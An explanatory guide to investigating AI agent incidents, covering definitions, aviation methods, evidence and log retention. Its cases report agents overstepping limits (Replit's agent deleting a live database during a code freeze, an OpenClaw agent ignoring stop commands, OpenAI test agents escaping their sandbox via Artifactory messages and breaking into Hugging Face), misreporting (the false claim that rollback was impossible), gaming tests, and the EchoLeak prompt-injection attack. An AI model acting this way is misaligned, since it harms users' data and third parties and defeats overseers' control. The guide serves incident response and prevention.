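# Investigating AI agent failures: procedures, owners and simulated incidents

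## What an AI agent incident is and what an investigation must establish

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write and run software, answer customers, handle email and manage databases. When an agent deletes the wrong data, leaks information or gets into a computer it wasn't authorized to use, someone has to find out what it did, why, and what would prevent a repeat. Investigating these incidents is a new practice that borrows mostly from computer security incident response and aircraft accident investigation, though neither fits agents exactly.

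Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to remove old test accounts from its customer database. The agent is based on a model, which takes in text and produces text. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the shop, which puts the agent to work, is the deployer. The model cannot delete anything on its own. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, assembles its input, runs the tool calls in its output, applies checks and returns the results. This cycle repeats until the task ends. The tools here are a database program and an email account. Permissions limit what the agent can do with them, so an agent with a read-only database password cannot delete accounts. The transcript is the stored record of the run's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes before it acts, and it may not reflect what caused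 the action.

Now suppose the agent deletes four thousand real customers. The instruction may have left "test account" undefined. The model may have assumed that every account without a recent purchase was a test account. The scaffold may have cut off a long warning from the database before it reached the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a similar failure, in which a coding agent leaves a bug in place because it never receives all the error messages. Somebody may also have given the agent an administrator's password because it was at hand. Usually, several of these are true at once.

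### Incidents and near misses

The most widely used definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the shop has had an incident even though nobody was hurt.

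The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" when harm could plausibly have followed but did not, and Perset and Aranda include near misses under it. A hazard can be a standing condition, such as the administrator's password being stored in the agent's settings, whereas a near miss is an event, such as when the agent issues the delete command but it fails because the database happens to be locked. Near misses let investigators study the same causes as in the real deletion without the data being lost, which is why other high-risk industries collect them systematically. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

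Definitions of an incident differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harms, while recent laws attach duties to narrower categories of their own. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether one model failing in the same way at many deployers is one incident or many. This question is more awkward for an investigator, because if the fault lies in the model, the shop's lost customers may be a small part of a larger failure that the shop cannot see.

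Security teams use another definition. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates security policy or threatens to. The word "imminently" extends the definition to some near misses. But every example given involves an attacker, whereas the shop's agent used a password that the shop had given it. A security team could reasonably conclude that the deletion was not theirs to handle, so it helps if a deployer decides in advance that harmful actions by its own agents trigger the incident response.

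### Response, investigation, reporting and correction

Once the response has started, it is easy to confuse four jobs. Response means stopping the harm, which the shop does by revoking the agent's password and restoring the accounts from a backup. Investigation means establishing what happened and why. Reporting means telling those entitled to know, perhaps the customers, a regulator or the model's developer. Correction means changing whatever allowed the deletion.

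Recovery, investigation and correction can each go ahead without the others, and problems arise when they do. A team that has restored the backup tends to feel finished. A shop that adds "never delete real customers" to the agent's instructions has made a correction without knowing whether the instructions were at fault, and has left the administrator's password where it was. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident and states that it gives no guidance on preventive or corrective action. A completed report form can also name a cause that nobody has established.

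The guide by Nelson and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-61, gives these jobs a place in a larger cycle. Its 2012 edition drew a circle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; then post-incident activity, which fed back into preparation. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the current revision, from April 2025, replaces the circle with three layers:

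- **Preparation** consists of Govern, Identify and Protect: setting policy and roles, understanding the risks, and maintaining safeguards. This work goes on whether or not there is an incident.
- **Incident response** consists of Detect, Respond and Recover: finding and confirming the incident, acting on it, and restoring what it damaged.
- **Improvement** lies between them. Lessons from any activity go into it as soon as somebody learns them, without waiting for a meeting at the end.

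Under Respond, the guide has separate headings for mitigation, analysis, and reporting and communication. Mitigation includes containment, which for an agent means stopping it and cutting off its access so that harm does not continue. Analysis is the investigation itself. Nelson and colleagues ask investigators to determine the sequence of events and the systems involved in each, look for underlying or systemic causes, and estimate the incident's size by checking for other possible targets. The shop would therefore have to check whether damage had been done anywhere else by the same agent or with the same password. Nelson and colleagues also ask investigators to record their own actions and protect the integrity of the evidence.

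The guide deliberately does not explain how to do any of this, on the grounds that the details change too often and differ too much between organisations. It recommends that organisations document roles and authority, including who may shut a system down, but only asks them to "consider" a lead for each incident. That seems too weak for agents, because the person running the response will want to close it, while the causes may take months to find. An investigation owner, the named person accountable for the investigation's conduct, findings and follow-up, has to stay in the role after the service is restored.

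Rehearsals also contribute to Improvement. Nelson and colleagues refer readers to an older NIST guide on them, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006). In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through a simulated incident without touching any equipment. In a functional exercise, or drill, they carry out their actual duties in a simulated environment. A live technical test checks whether a system works in conditions as close as possible to real operation. For example, it could measure how many seconds pass between revoking an agent's password and the agent's last successful action.

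### What aviation contributes

Accident investigators have long doubted that an accident has a single "root cause", the term security guides use. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites estimates that human error plays at least some part in 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents. It argues that the figure explains very little because it doesn't show why the crew erred.

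Their system, HFACS, builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Some holes are active failures, the acts directly linked to the accident, while others are latent failures, which may go unnoticed for weeks or longer. Shappell and Wiegmann identified the holes using data from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined the system with other military and civilian data. HFACS has four levels, and an investigator works backwards through them from the accident. The last column below applies them to the shop.

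| Level | In aviation | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The crew fails to scan its instruments | The agent runs a delete command on real accounts |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, poor communication in the cockpit | A vague instruction; a warning that never reached the model |
| Unsafe supervision | A supervisor sends two inexperienced pilots into bad weather at night | A manager allows the administrator's password and requires no approval for deletions |
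| Organisational influences | Budget cuts reduce training and flying time | The firm rushes the agent into use and never tests its backups |

In 1972 an airliner descended into the Florida Everglades at night while its crew was busy with a burnt-out indicator light. The altitude hold had disengaged by accident, and nobody was watching the altitude. A useful investigation has to ask why no one had the job of flying the aircraft, since blaming the bulb would be absurd and blaming the crew's inattention would explain little by itself. Each of these conditions is a contributing cause, meaning that without it the accident would have been less likely or less harmful.

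An investigator can use the levels to decide where to look, but still needs evidence that a failure occurred there. For example, Shappell and Wiegmann discuss a 1982 crash into the Potomac River, in which the captain dismissed the first officer's doubts about the engine instruments and took off in icing conditions with too little thrust. They suggest that pairing a dominant captain with a junior colleague was perhaps "equally responsible", but acknowledge that the accident report did not specifically address this. Their suggestion is a good hypothesis that an investigation would still have to test.

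HFACS also separates errors, in which people fail to achieve what they intended, from violations, in which they wilfully disregard a rule. Agent researchers similarly distinguish mistakes, where the agent did not realise it was acting against its user's intent, from misalignment, where it did realise and went ahead. Other parts of HFACS fit agents poorly, because models do not get tired or ill, and much of what shapes their behaviour happens in training at a different company. Ezell and colleagues therefore rework the chain for agents, so that it runs from design choices through the circumstances of use to errors in the agent's own processing. One of their examples goes back to training changes at OpenAI, where an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company's best explanation, which no deployer could have worked out from its own records, was that several changes that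 each seemed beneficial had done harm in combination.

Aviation investigations also keep learning separate from blame. The rules for international investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. According to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an explanation from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, an investigation's sole objective is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. If the findings will be grounds for dismissal, the employee who pasted in the administrator's password has little reason to volunteer what the investigator needs to know.

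But in aviation, the no-blame rule applies to an investigation run by a state, normally the one where the accident happened. The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured may each appoint a representative. A preliminary report follows within 30 days, and ICAO encourages a public final report within twelve months. A company that investigates its own agent can adopt the no-blame principle without any of this. Its staff may well speak more freely, but outsiders have only the company's word that the findings are complete.

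### Where agents strain ordinary procedures

Both traditions make assumptions about evidence that don't hold for agents. One is that repeating the steps that led to a failure will usually reproduce it. An engineer who repeats the steps that crashed an ordinary program will often see it crash again, but a model's output usually involves random choice, so the same input can lead to a different action the next time. A replay is a new run of the same or a similar model in a reconstruction of the incident, and one replay without the failure proves little. If the shop's agent deletes real customers in 5 percent of runs, the chance that twenty replays all come out clean is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. It takes 59 replays to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

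AI Investigations, a practitioner website whose maintainer signs only as "ESI", describes findings from reproduction as rates rather than facts. The same is true of findings from a counterfactual test, which is a replay with one condition changed. Suppose the agent misbehaves in two of twenty runs with the vague instruction and in none of twenty with a clear one. If the wording made no difference, both failures would still fall among the vague-instruction runs by chance about a quarter of the time.

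The agent may also still be acting when the investigation begins, through a scheduled job or a second copy. Because stopping an agent can destroy evidence, AI Investigations advises responders to revoke its credentials first, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and to kill the process only as a last step. The site overstates the novelty of this decision when it says that cybersecurity never had to make it. Nelson and colleagues discuss the same conflict between quick recovery and thorough investigation, and warn that an attacker left running for observation may compromise further systems. Agent incidents differ in the evidence that can be lost, because the text the model was working from may exist only in the running session if the scaffold did not save it.

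The evidence is also spread across several parties. The shop has its database logs. The developer has the model and knows how it was trained, the scaffold may come from a software supplier, and a cloud company may host all of it. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single party can see every sign of harm. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident collections depend on voluntary submissions and usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought, so they do not supply the missing evidence. Unless a contract already obliges the supplier and the developer to keep and share their records, the shop will depend on their goodwill.

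The chain of thought is often the most revealing evidence, but it can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent openly planned, in its written reasoning, to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite research which found that penalising a model for such thoughts can teach it to hide the behaviour. Incriminating reasoning is therefore a strong lead, but the absence of it does not show that the agent behaved properly. An explanation that the agent gives afterwards is weaker evidence still, because the model generates it in answer to a question. AI Investigations treats such statements as artifacts to examine, not as testimony.

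Finally, an agent with write access to its own logs may have altered them. Investigators have to establish early which records the agent had no permission to change, and check the rest against those. Even an unaltered transcript can mislead, because some scaffolds shorten a long run by replacing its earlier parts with a summary. The instruction to spare real customers may appear at the start of the transcript but have been missing from the model's input when it issued the command. Investigators therefore need the exact input at each step, but in June 2026 AI Investigations reported no known standard for preserving it.

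## EchoLeak and Replit: the records an investigation needs

In two well-known cases from 2025, the people affected did not control the model and could see only part of what it had done. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The flaw let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email. In the other case, an agent run by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then gave him false information about whether he could restore it. Outsiders know roughly what happened in both cases but very little about why.

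### EchoLeak

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, new problems surfaced in May, and Aim kept its findings private until Microsoft had resolved the problems. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The attack used prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent reads as material for its task but then follows as an instruction. The attacker would hide the instructions in an email. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with other material, follow the instructions and send private information out. Aim called this a "zero-click" attack, which is slightly misleading. The recipient never had to click on the email, but the retrieval happened while somebody was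 using Copilot, as Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agent Incident Registry*.

In its one-sentence official description, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) republishes, Microsoft says that command injection lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 because its analysts did not think that an attacker could also alter data or that the effects could reach beyond Copilot. The GCVE entry contains nothing that would settle the disagreement, such as prompts, logs or an account of the defences that failed. It also has no version number, because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers.

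It is also hard to check whether anyone used the flaw against a real company. Microsoft told reporters that it had affected no customers, and on 14 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. To confirm this independently, someone would need to know what Copilot read and sent for each customer before the fix. Under the OECD's definitions, EchoLeak is a hazard because nobody has documented any harm.

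### Replit

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for people starting software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent, which wrote and ran the code on Replit's platform. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his database. It did so during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

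Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July. In a post that NDTV quotes, he called it "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem to determine what had happened. Since Replit ran the systems, his confirmation is better evidence than anything Lemkin could see. But in June 2026, AI Investigations still listed the case as having no published investigation.

The two men also agree that development work and live customer data used the same database, which is probably the most important condition. SaaStr admits it had never realised this, and Replit's first correction was to separate development from live data automatically.

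The freeze consisted of Lemkin's instructions to the agent. Fortune (2025) described it as a protective measure intended to prevent changes to live systems, which could be read as a technical lock. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and added that the agent had broken it again seconds later. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes these posts with their dates.

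The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state because it had destroyed every version. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback reverses database changes. TechTarget reported Masad's explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SaaStr files the false statement under both deception and hallucination, although these would be different findings. The problem would be more serious if the agent had the documentation and misreported it than if it never had it, but outsiders cannot tell which happened.

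The reason for the deletion has the weakest support. Press reports and SaaStr's account repeat the agent's own explanation, given when Lemkin questioned it afterwards, that it "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent also admitted disregarding an instruction to show all proposed changes first. Investigators could check the empty results in a query log and the instruction in the transcript, but no log could confirm that the agent panicked.

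The accounts also conflict on small details. SaaStr puts the deletion after nine days of work, but Lemkin had called 17 July day seven and announced the deletion a day later. SaaStr also links his eleven warnings in capital letters to the code freeze, while The Register mentions them just after reporting that the agent invented 4,000 fictional people. These conflicts don't suggest bad faith, since people were reconstructing a stressful week from memory and screenshots. Timestamped records would probably resolve most of them.

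### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues identify the records an investigator would need to test each possible cause of an agent incident. Their causal chain consists of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the scaffold, and the system prompt, which contains instructions the developer adds to every conversation. A fault in any of these can produce the same failure for many users. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

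Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a tool that fails or has more access than the task needs, or missing, misleading or malicious information. For example, a support agent that normally checks a customer's order history may give generic advice on a busy day because the order system rejected its requests.

Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does with its input. Ezell and colleagues distinguish four, and illustrate them with an agent that is adding Stripe payments to a website:

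- **Observation:** the agent overlooks a route that already exists in the website's code and plans a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it misunderstands what a subscription is, so it never writes the code that bills customers automatically.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details when Stripe supplies a safer one.
- **Action execution:** it leaves out proper error handling as it writes the code.

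The names describe visible faults in the agent's output and do not imply that a model thinks like a person. The boundaries between the three categories are also loose. For example, an injected email is a contextual factor, but the failure to filter it is a system factor, and the two may need different repairs from different companies.

The table summarizes which records they link to which causes, what they advise including in an incident report, and what they say developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask. Much of the material is left out of the report because full logs contain personal data and system documentation can be commercially sensitive.

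| Record | Causes it helps identify | In the report | Retained for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt; logs of scaffold components | System | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of each component |
| User's prompts; emails, web pages and other outside text | Contextual | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete text that the agent received |
| Chain of thought; responses and actions; timestamps and identifiers | All three | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete records, with the details that link them to a session |
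| System documentation, change logs and code | System | Links to public documentation; exact model and system version | Training details, evaluation results, changes in each version, scaffold code |
| Settings, such as the random seed; access to the model | All three, mainly by reconstructing the incident | Non-sensitive settings | Secure access to the same version in the same environment |
| Tool information | Contextual | Name, version, possible actions, instructions, access requirements | Each attempted action and its result, how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after, errors |

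The mapping seems too strict in treating outside text as evidence of contextual factors only. To show that an agent overlooked a warning, an investigator first has to show that the warning was in its input. The chain of thought is therefore not enough to establish a cognitive error, because doing so requires comparing the model's input with its output.

### What the framework can settle in each case

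For EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues could fill in each category only partly. Copilot's scaffold did not filter out the malicious input or catch the confidential output. The attacker's email supplied the context. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To determine which happened, an investigator would need the email that Copilot ingested, the intermediate prompts, the chain of thought and the outputs. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the patch's change log, which matters because new problems surfaced a month after Microsoft's first fix.

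More evidence is available on Replit. At least two contextual factors have good support: the agent could write to live data and, if Masad is right, it lacked the documentation about rollback. By Lemkin's account, the platform offered no way to enforce a freeze, which looks like a system factor. The kind of error the agent itself made remains open, because the public evidence fits all four kinds.

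| Possible error | What it would mean at Replit | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The freeze instruction was in the model's input, but the agent took no account of it | The exact input at the step of the deletion; the chain of thought |
| Understanding | The agent took the live database for a test copy, or took the empty results to mean that there was nothing to lose | The database names and results that it received; the chain of thought |
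| Decision-making | The agent acknowledged the freeze and deleted the data anyway | The chain of thought, then replays |
| Action execution | A command with a smaller purpose deleted more than intended | The command itself and the database's log |

If the freeze instruction had dropped out of the agent's input, the scaffold would be at fault, and the agent would not have disobeyed anything. The deletion would count as misalignment rather than a mistake only if the agent recognised the freeze and went ahead anyway. Lemkin's screenshots cannot establish that, because the agent wrote its confession after the deletion.

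Replit made its corrections without publishing an answer. Separating the databases was sensible because it should prevent this kind of deletion whichever of the four explanations is correct. But better documentation for the agent will help only if missing documentation caused the false statement about rollback.

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an agent working for a man named Grigorev had erased the live network, services and database of his site, including years of course data. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had led the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He also blamed himself for letting the agent both make and execute the changes, which removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He was well placed to find these causes because the laptop and the working arrangement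 were his own, whereas Lemkin had no such view of Replit's platform. But Grigorev's explanation covers only the context, and an investigator would still want to know why the agent did not stop to ask.

### The first hours

Many of these records are easy to lose on the first day. AI Investigations' *First Hours* is a guide to the first four hours, intended for someone who may be alone at three in the morning. It dates from June 2026, and its maintainer wrote it from public cases and is still asking for reports from people who have used it in a real incident. In outline, it asks the responder to do the following:

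1. **Note the time and decide what is urgent.** Danger to people comes first, then irreversible loss of data, then money, then reputation. If harm is still spreading, the guide suggests watching the agent for 60 seconds where this is safe, since its behaviour is evidence. For a deletion in progress, that is a minute too long.
2. **Take away the agent's access.** Revoke its passwords, access tokens and live sessions at each service it can use, and go on to disconnecting, suspending or killing it only if the harm continues.
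3. **Look for anything still running.** The agent may have created scheduled tasks, other agents, new accounts or cloud services.
4. **Copy the records that vanish soonest.** The live session and the process's memory disappear when the process ends. Next come the agent's local files, the model provider's logs, the logs of each tool, and anything the agent published.
5. **Ask the providers to preserve their logs, on the same day.** The request should name the account and the time window, and ask for longer retention during the investigation.
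6. **Write down what happened and what is still unknown.** This means a log of every action the responders take, a list of everything the agent had access to, and a list of open questions. Each copied file should get a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
7. **Collect witnesses' accounts separately.** They should write them before talking to each other and, if possible, before reading the agent's output.

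The responder should also record the exact model name, version and settings immediately, because providers can update a model without notice, and within weeks it may be impossible to tell what was running.

Typing a stop command to the agent does not count as containment. In February 2026, an agent built with the OpenClaw software kept deleting emails from a Meta employee's inbox despite repeated stop commands, until the employee killed the process at the machine. A responder can still give the command once and record the result while revoking access by other means.

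Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* puts the steps in a different order. For the most serious incidents, it begins with a kill switch, then isolates the agent and preserves the audit logs. It also calls for snapshots of the session's state, but doesn't explain how to take one if the kill switch has already ended the session. The kill switch may well be the right first step when an agent is moving money and nobody is sure which accounts it can use. In most other cases, revoking the agent's access should stop the harm almost as quickly and save more of the evidence. But revocation won't stop an agent that is deleting files on the machine it runs on, so in that case the responder has to suspend the process first.

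A customer using a hosted agent such as Copilot or Replit's cannot suspend the agent's process or copy its memory. The customer can still revoke its access to any outside accounts, save the conversation and send the preservation request, but depends on the provider for everything else.

Recovery can destroy evidence too. According to the guide that The Stack quotes, Replit's rollback reversed the AI's conversation context along with the database. The rollback that restored Lemkin's data may therefore have removed some of the records an investigator would want to read. He had screenshots, but they show only what he chose to capture. It is safer to save the conversation and a copy of the damaged database before restoring anything, and there should be time to do so once the agent has lost its access.

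Repairs create a similar conflict. AI Investigations advises against any patch or change of settings. EU law also forbids such changes to some systems if they would affect the later analysis of causes. Applied literally to every system, the paper's advice would have left Copilot open to attack. Saving a copy of the old version and its settings before applying the patch resolves most of the conflict.

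The guide advises against asking the agent why it acted as it did, at least at this stage. The question adds text to the session, and a fluent answer can influence how witnesses remember events. Lemkin asked the agent for explanations and had it rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, and the press based its story on the answers. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements. The practical reason for not asking may be stronger than the forensic one, because Lemkin nearly gave up on data that he could recover.

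AI Investigations calls for a provisional list of explanations by the fourth hour: a malfunction, manipulation by an outsider, an agent pursuing a goal of its own, a mistake by the operator, or an event that did not happen as described. For each, the responder notes what evidence would distinguish it from the others. EchoLeak was clearly manipulation. Replit fits the list less neatly. The shared database was a configuration fault, but Replit was responsible for the configuration, while Lemkin gave the agent its instructions.

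### How long to keep the logs

A preservation request only helps if the logs still exist. Suppose an agent leaks a customer file on 1 September 2026, and the model provider deletes each day's logs after 30 days. The log of the leak is deleted on 1 October. The customer complains on 5 October, and the company sends its request within the hour. By then the provider's logs go back only to 5 September, so it can't supply the log of the leak even if it cooperates fully.

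Backups can expire sooner. Replit keeps scheduled backups for 7 days on its Core plan, and customers on its Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can choose 7, 14 or 28 days. On 5 October, even the longest setting would reach back only to 7 September. The customer has to turn these backups on, and they pause when the database has been inactive for more than a day. Both investigators and the people restoring the data need them. Investigators can use a backup from before the incident to see what data the agent was working with.

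A retention period has to cover the time until someone notices the incident, plus the time the provider takes to act on a request, plus the days of earlier activity the investigator needs for comparison. With 34 days to discovery, 3 for the provider and 14 of earlier activity, the minimum is 51 days.

Providers' terms often fall short of this. When Ezell and colleagues looked in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. The longer period might not cover an accidental deletion, which need not look like a violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which the provider stores nothing by default and so would have nothing to preserve if asked. Terms change and differ between contracts, so a deployer has to check its own before an incident. In its workflow,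 Microsoft suggests keeping technical traces for 90 days, and records of approvals and policy decisions for the length of the investigation plus three years.

Even 90 days of logs would not have covered the whole period when EchoLeak could be exploited. A company that first heard of the flaw on 11 June 2025 could have looked back only to 13 March, but Aim had reported it in January. With 30 days of logs, the company could have looked back only to 12 May, after Microsoft's first fix, so it could not have found out whether anyone had used the flaw against it before that fix.

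The main objection to keeping all logs for a year is privacy. Full logs of an assistant like Copilot would gather in one place the same confidential emails that EchoLeak put at risk, and each extra month of logs would give a thief more to steal. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. They would set a longer period from the start where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent makes purchases from a user's account.

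That compromise seems right, but it still loses the text of any incident discovered late. A deployer can reduce the loss by keeping a smaller record for much longer than the full one, with only the time of each action, the tool, the permission that allowed it and the model version. For Replit, this record would have shown when the agent ran the destructive command and against which database, but not why.

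Cost is a weaker objection to storing every model input than it first appears, because most of the text is repeated. A model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the hundredth input is 200,000 tokens long, and storing all hundred inputs separately takes about 10 million tokens. A scaffold that stores each piece of text once, with a list of the pieces in each input, can reproduce every input exactly from little more than 200,000 tokens, or roughly a megabyte of text. Storage will still be a noticeable expense for a company that runs millions of such tasks, which is a reason to keep records longer for some agents than for others.

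### What public catalogues capture

When the records are gone or private, an investigator may check public collections to see whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit, *Incident 1152*, is based on five press reports. An automatic classifier has labelled it an unintentional failure due to "lack of capability or robustness", but no published investigation supports that conclusion about the cause. The summary also mentions significant data loss, although Lemkin had posted on 19 July that the rollback worked.

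Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry by searching 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records. They found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation, and any field the source does not cover is marked unknown. The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations. It counts Replit as real harm but not EchoLeak, because nobody has documented a customer affected by EchoLeak.

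Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38 percent, but the share depends almost entirely on how a case became public. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks observed in the wild and failures without an attacker, compared with 5 of the 285 records of vulnerabilities that researchers reported and demonstrations that they staged. The 38 percent therefore reflects the mix of cases that people publish, which seldom includes safeguards that worked. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the figure as the risk of using an agent.

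The unknown fields matter most to an investigator. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard worked or failed. The field for the agent's access to tools is unknown in every record. Nobody can therefore use the registry to find out whether narrower permissions prevent deletions, even though excessive access is among the most obvious contributing causes at Replit. A deployer could also disclose tool access without revealing a customer's data, so this gap is harder to excuse than missing chains of thought.

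A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the first curator's labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. A quotation proves only that somebody made a claim. Their paper cites Replit as a case of real data loss without mentioning that Lemkin got the data back.

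The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that each hide an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. A company that relied on InjecAgent would test for something like EchoLeak but never for a deletion like Replit's, which involved no attacker. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker involved, and 87 of them did real harm.

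## OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike Lemkin, who had only screenshots after the Replit deletion, OpenAI had almost everything an investigator could want: the models and their training history, the scaffold, the chains of thought, and the staff who had run the test. But the findings could also harm OpenAI the most.

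The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. To learn the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They misused it to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part.

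### The timeline

Most of the dates below come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to get around the block on internet access and fails |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in Artifactory |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; at about this time an internal team notices |
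| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings Artifactory down; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's live systems until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
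| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its forensic account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report |

Where the timeline starts depends on what counts as misconduct. OpenAI's list of events goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a stray file to Artifactory. The blog post that accompanied the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), begins with the first message on 12 May. The post lists the rebuild of Artifactory under 8 July, but according to the report, the new version was online early on 6 July.

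Sources differ on two other dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, but the later, more detailed report gives 17 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the forensic account's publication to 27 July. A month later, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gave 29 July, the date of the earlier article itself.

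The length of the intrusion has also caused confusion. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents spent only the last two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. Before that, they were working from other people's systems.

### Three warnings before the intrusion

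People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting onto the internet. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. They traced it to ExploitGym, recognised the message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. They took it offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

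OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, but the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI doesn't explain why that information never reached the leaders, and it leaves the 27 June alert out of both the blog post and the report's closing list of key events. OpenAI writes in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it writes that they should have.

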